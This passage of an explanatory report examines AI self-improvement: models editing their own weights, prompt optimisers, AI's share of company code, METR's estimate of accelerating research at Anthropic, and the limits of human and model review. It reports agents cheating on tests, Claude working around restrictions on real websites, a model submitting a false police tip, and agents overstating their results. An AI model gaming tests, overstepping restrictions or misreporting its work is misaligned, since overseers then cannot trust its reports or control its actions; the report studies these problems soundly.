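which removes 5% of what each matrix *W* contributes in that direction. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

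In a later series of eight sessions, the software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points. It added 0.5 to one type of setting throughout the model, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times before reaching the token limit. The edit seems to have helped the model finish its answers rather than taught it new mathematics.

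Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy never fell over the eight sessions, because each submitted edit did better than the one it replaced. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three unrelated edits would appear in increasing order of accuracy by chance one time in six.

The model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The model found the matrix because it contained a value 1,397 times the typical size, then limited extreme values in it and 19 others. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Repairing only the faulty matrix would have given 55.0%.

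Smaller models from the same family could not do this. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit to its own weights that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, the 4-billion-parameter model withdrew its harmful edits, and the 2-billion-parameter model made none.

### Why many changes stay in text

Changing text takes far fewer attempts than training. ReAPO needed at most 900 rollouts for HotpotQA. If the nine models in the *Agent-Reflex* experiment tried every practice task once, they made about 557 × 60 × 9 ≈ 300,000 attempts before the training began. The training produced a more general ability, but a company that wants one agent to follow its own scheduling rules has little reason to go to that effort.

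Text is also easy to check. Someone reading ReAPO's insurance prompt could have found the instruction to answer in plain text and deleted it. Fan and colleagues' weight edits are short programs, so a developer can reverse them too, but the code shows only that a setting rose by 0.5. The developer would need to run tests to find out what else the edit changed.

Prompts are often the only option for a model with closed weights, and they can work on more than one model. On HoVer, the prompts that ReAPO developed with GPT-4.1 Mini raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 36.9% to 53.5%. A weakness of prompts is that models differ in how well they follow them. ReAPO's privacy instructions for PUPA scored 91.4% with GPT-4.1 Mini, which followed them loosely, and 95.9% with Qwen3.5-9B.

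### Changing prompts and weights together

Developers can combine scaffold changes with model training. TechTalks' *How self-improving harnesses are rewriting the agent engineering playbook* (2026) describes a system that does both at the same time. Changing only the scaffold gave an average gain of 14.5%, and training the model as well added 4.7%. The model can learn to use each new scaffold. *SIA* also reports that combining the two kinds of update produced gains that neither achieved alone. In *SIA*, the open model gpt-oss-120b does the tasks and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acts as the "meta-agent" and "feedback-agent", so neither model is improving itself unaided.

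Another way to combine them is to train one model to write prompts for another. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* uses GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, to train a model that writes a prompt for each task. A ReAct agent with fixed weights then uses the prompt. On HoVer, the share of relevant pages the agent found rose by 7.33 points, and its answer score on HotpotQA rose by 10.98. The gain on GSM8K's mathematics problems was small. The method also benefited more from extra rollouts than reflective search did. It could in principle improve an agent with closed weights, because only the prompt-writer needs training.

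These combinations support the claim that the methods share techniques, but the methods have not become one procedure. Developers still choose where to store an improvement based on how widely it applies, how often the agent will need it and whether they can change the model's weights.

### What moves into the model and what stays outside

In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026) expects that many of the gains from scaffolds will move into models, but that people will still have to specify goals and context. She also thinks it is hard to forecast how much future self-improvement will rely on scaffolds. According to the newsletter Latent Space, many readers took the post to mean that recursive self-improvement would come from changing scaffolds rather than from models editing their own weights. Four months later, an experiment by Fan and colleagues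 showed that models can edit their own weights directly, though so far with modest gains.

The evidence mostly fits Weng's forecast. Agent-Reflex moved written recovery rules into a model's weights, and GPT-5 could write good prompts for public tests with almost no feedback. But GPT-5 still needed traces to learn the rules for scheduling meetings. General training also would not teach the delivery-date agent that this particular shop counts months from zero, so someone or something has to supply such facts.

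The claim that these methods need less human input is therefore partly right. ReAPO uses the same procedure for every task, whereas GEPA can require a feedback function written for each one. Agents built the databases and tools for Agent-Reflex, and no person chose the edits that Qwen3.5-27B made to its weights. But all three methods relied on tasks whose results could be scored, and Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm each new version of a model before anyone uses it.

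### Whether self-improvement accelerates

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Some surveys place today's agents on that route. The full title of *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, by Gao, Geng and colleagues, puts them on the path to artificial superintelligence, although the survey treats full autonomy as an aspiration. Shared technique and falling human effort would not be enough to show that agents are on this route, because Good's argument also requires each improvement to increase the ability to make the next.

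In their September 2026 survey of recursive self-improvement, Wu and colleagues conclude that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement is unrestricted or reliably accelerates. They name the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and independent testing as the main constraints. Their conclusion is about systems that improve themselves, so AI could still speed up research by helping the people who do it, even if no agent ran the whole process alone.

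A larger audit, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), supports their caution. It examined 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, meaning a better procedure for making changes. Only 4 of the 26 tested that claim strictly, by giving an earlier and a later improver the same starting points and budget. The later improver won in three of these, and the fourth had mixed results. An AI assistant did much of the audit's first reading and made many mistakes, but a separate coder checked all the improver comparisons.

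When improvers start from different agents, it is hard to tell whether a large gain reflects a good improver or an agent that was easy to improve. Chen and colleagues give an example in which any improver raises one agent's score by 0.1 and another's by 0.8, because the second is easier to improve. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later one on the second, the gains seem to accelerate even though the two improvers are equally good.

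A run of new records is also weak evidence of a real gain. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which has any effect, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If the noise in each score is independent, the *i*th version tested has a 1 in *i* chance of being the best yet, so the expected number of records after the original is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2. AIDE² set seven records in 100 attempts, which is not far above that. Its success on three benchmarks that were not used in the search is much better evidence.

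The clearest positive result in the audit comes from a system called MetaRSI. Starting from two copies of the same system, its original improver added 4.9 points and its updated improver added 7.2, so the update made the improver better by 2.3 points. Acceleration would require the next update to produce a larger gain than 2.3 points, which means the next improver would have to add more than 9.5 points from the same starting point and with the same budget.

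## What people still do

In the delivery-date repair, the coding agent writes all the new code, but the programmer chooses which fault to fix and writes the request. The programmer has already written the known cases that the tests use and set the rule that every test must pass. They give the agent permission to edit files, and they read its change before the shop relies on it. If a parcel still arrives on the wrong day, the shop will complain to the programmer.

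That makes seven human tasks, and the methods for improving agents affect them very unevenly:

| Human task | Self-prompting | Tool learning | Self-reflection | Lessons and skills | Prompt optimisers | Scaffold rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Writing instructions | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
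| Supplying examples | Removes | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Defining the metric | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Approving actions | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Checking results | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Answering for results | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

The only task that has disappeared is writing worked examples to make a model reason in steps, which current models do without being asked. Nearly all the other work saved is in writing instructions and checking results. GEPA can start from a single line of instruction, and a lead agent writes its sub-agents' prompts. However, skills written by people still work better than those that agents wrote without practice. Weng's forecast that people will keep specifying goals and context fits the first row of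 the table.

Prompt optimisers need more examples than a person writing a prompt by hand would. GEPA used 450 tasks with known answers for HotpotQA alone. With these examples, a program can check thousands of rollouts that nobody would have time to read. People set the standard that the program applies, and agents sometimes raise the score without doing the task.

Whether a person must approve an agent's commands depends more on the user's settings than on the method. In AutoGPT, a single option turned on continuous mode, which removed the approval step without making the agent any better at telling safe commands from harmful ones.

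### Share of code and share of work

AI companies often describe their own use of agents by the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the code.

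Companies count the share of code written by AI in different ways. Anthropic's figure covers lines in production code that its software can trace to Claude. Ordinary code generators produce some of the remaining lines, so people type less than 20% by hand. The 90% or more given by the company's leaders also includes scripts and experimental code. Such claims have also overstated AI's share. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the 90% figure when it first circulated in 2025. In January 2026 the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that AI wrote all of his code, while a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was 70% to 90%. Microsoft and Salesforce had reported about 30%.

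AI can write most of a company's code even when people fully delegate few of the changes to it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Suppose a programmer working on a shop's software asks an agent for ten changes of 50 lines each, and the agent writes all 500 lines. In nine of the ten, the programmer has to step in, perhaps to explain that the shop doesn't deliver on Sundays or to reject a first attempt. AI has written 100% of the code, but the programmer has fully delegated only 10% of the changes. Line counts also give great weight to long, routine jobs. Moving 5,000 lines to a new version of a programming language adds more to the total than a hundred difficult fixes of ten lines each.

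DeepMind's figure measures how often people were involved, but not how much effort they spent, since steering can mean one short sentence or an afternoon's work.

A closer measure of delegation is how often Anthropic's staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over mid-task. This rate fell steadily for a year. A separate copy of Claude judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions passed in May 2026, about 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In one incident, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days.

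Fewer corrections could mean that the agent is doing better work or that the people supervising it are paying less attention. If the programmer stops reading the agent's changes, a judge that looks for corrections will find none. Anthropic's figures probably reflect a real improvement, since Claude also improved on tests with fixed checks, but the correction rate alone isn't enough to show that.

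OpenAI's agents do some parts of research well and others badly, a pattern that *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) calls a "jagged frontier". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Dividing the work by job title, with agents doing the engineering and people the research, would therefore misassign some tasks.

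### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company accepts that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and a simple model of research work shows why.

Suppose each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If the other work originally took a share *s* of a researcher's time, then even instant coding can raise the number of projects, and the amount of code they need, by a factor of at most

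1/*s*.

If researchers originally split their time equally between coding and other work, speeding up only the coding could at most double their output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, applied this bottleneck argument to Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code. To reach that figure by speeding up coding alone, researchers would originally have had to spend at least seven-eighths of their time coding. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

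Engineers are probably now producing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such work is useful, but it doesn't mean the engineer's other projects moved forward by four years.

Staff members' own estimates don't settle the matter either. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing of the questions and earlier research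 showing that people calibrate such answers poorly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR then measured how fast the models themselves were improving, which avoids some of the problems with counting code. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

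METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The details below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

| Measure | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall estimate | About 2 times |
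| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR says the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR also guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress has doubled, this means it would be running at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain, and outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

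A company can also underestimate the effect of its own agents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. He writes that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away. But a doubling in which people still choose the goals is different from a loop that runs without them. METR's estimate is also for well-specified tasks, where someone has already decided what counts as success.

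Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although agents had automated some parts of it. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists build its successors.

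*Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind has also begun to delegate more than coding, letting agents control a share of its computing power and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The lab hasn't disclosed how large that share is, and Kavukcuoglu thinks full recursive self-improvement is still far away. The October finding deserves more weight than an interview because it came from an assessment of the whole research process, but the lab may have changed in the weeks between the two.

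### The work that doesn't speed up

If agents speed up one part of a job, the remaining parts take up more of the total time. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall gain. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Suppose a project takes ten hours, with seven spent writing code and three spent choosing what to build and checking it. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 hours, which is about 2.7 times faster. Even if the coding were instant, the other three hours would remain, so the project could be at most about 3.3 times faster.

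At Anthropic, agents produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science: Early Insights*, September 2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. An essay from Google DeepMind also describes validation as science's new bottleneck.

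The seven-hour estimate has the same weakness as Anthropic's staff poll, because people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. The question about backlogs concerns something easier to notice, but a longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily a problem. A scientist who used to test the only idea they had may now choose the best of ten. The backlog is a problem if nobody can tell which ideas are good without testing them all.

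### What a score hides

A developer who runs an optimiser overnight might find that the repair agent's score has risen from 70% to 85%. The agent may have become better at repairs, or it may have learned to change the tests. The developer can tell which only by looking at the traces or the repaired programs.

How many traces a person needs to read depends on how often the agent cheats. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents across 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If an agent cheats in a share *c* of its runs, a person who reads *n* randomly chosen traces has a probability of

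1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

of seeing at least one case. The last column gives the number of traces needed to raise this probability to 95%:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Traces to read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

A developer who reads traces would soon catch Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating, but one who read 20 traces from GPT-6.2 Astra would still have an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong. This assumes that the reader recognises every cheat, which is optimistic for long traces. The cheating rates also come from Gray Swan's scenarios and may be quite different in everyday work. Still, the agents that cheat least are the hardest to check by reading traces, and people may reasonably stop reading them just when the remaining cheating has become difficult to find.

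An agent can cause harm that doesn't affect its score. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. A metric that records only whether the agent finished its task can't distinguish such a run from one in which the agent respected the restriction.

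In July 2026 a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. Anthropic had to answer to the police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restricted what the agents could do instead of requiring people to approve individual actions, so it didn't depend on anyone reading a trace in time.

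### Fewer human hours, or different ones

Some think people are doing steadily less of the work. Anthropic expects them to stop writing code entirely once AI writes it as well as they do, and to review the AI's code instead. Others expect people to be as busy as before, but working on goals and evaluation.

Both can be true of the same person. In the ten-hour project, instant coding would cut the human time to three hours, all spent choosing and checking. If the programmer then took on enough projects to fill the working week, choosing and checking would take up all of it instead of 30%. Human work on evaluation would more than triple, even though each project needed less human work. The disagreement is about whether those three hours will shrink too.

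Agents have made the most progress where people set the goal and the metric in advance. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up a small training program that must still pass its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster.

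Agents have also designed their own experiments. Anthropic asked them to find ways to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they narrowed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

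In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, people will keep doing the work that no program can score, and there may be a lot of it.

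A test by the research group Epoch AI supports them up to a point. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", so a person who relied on the agents' own reports could easily be misled.

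Both projects had a numerical score, so automatic scoring doesn't explain why agents managed 97% in Anthropic's project and 15% in Epoch's. Anthropic's agents competed with two people who had a week, whereas Epoch's had to match a published technique, and researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked. An agent may do better than a typical researcher does in a week and still fall well short of the best result from a whole field.

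### Models as testers and judges

Checking is also cognitive work, so models can learn to do it, which is the most serious objection to the idea that only people will ever do evaluation. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer already checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. The company ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds.

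Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. Suppose 90 in every 1,000 changes contain a bug and a reviewer catches a third of them, which leaves 60. A second reviewer with the same skill but unrelated blind spots would reduce that to 40. An identical copy of the first might still leave nearly 60. The same problem arises when a model tests its own program, because one misunderstanding of the task can affect both the program and its test.

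Anthropic also tested whether models could take over some of the judgement in research. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better in 51% of comparisons for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

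All 129 were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, someone who always followed Mythos Preview would improve on the researcher's choice about 42% of the time. The model would be more useful to a researcher who could tell when to ask for its advice, which also takes judgement. But models have improved quickly on this test, and nothing in the results suggests that they have reached a limit.

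Even a very good tester needs some facts that aren't in the code. A model could write more thorough tests for the delivery-date program than the programmer did, covering leap years, time zones and public holidays, but it couldn't work out from the program whether the shop has promised its customers Sunday deliveries. It could ask, and someone at the shop could answer in a few seconds. People would still have to define what counts as a correct date, but that would be much less work than writing the tests.
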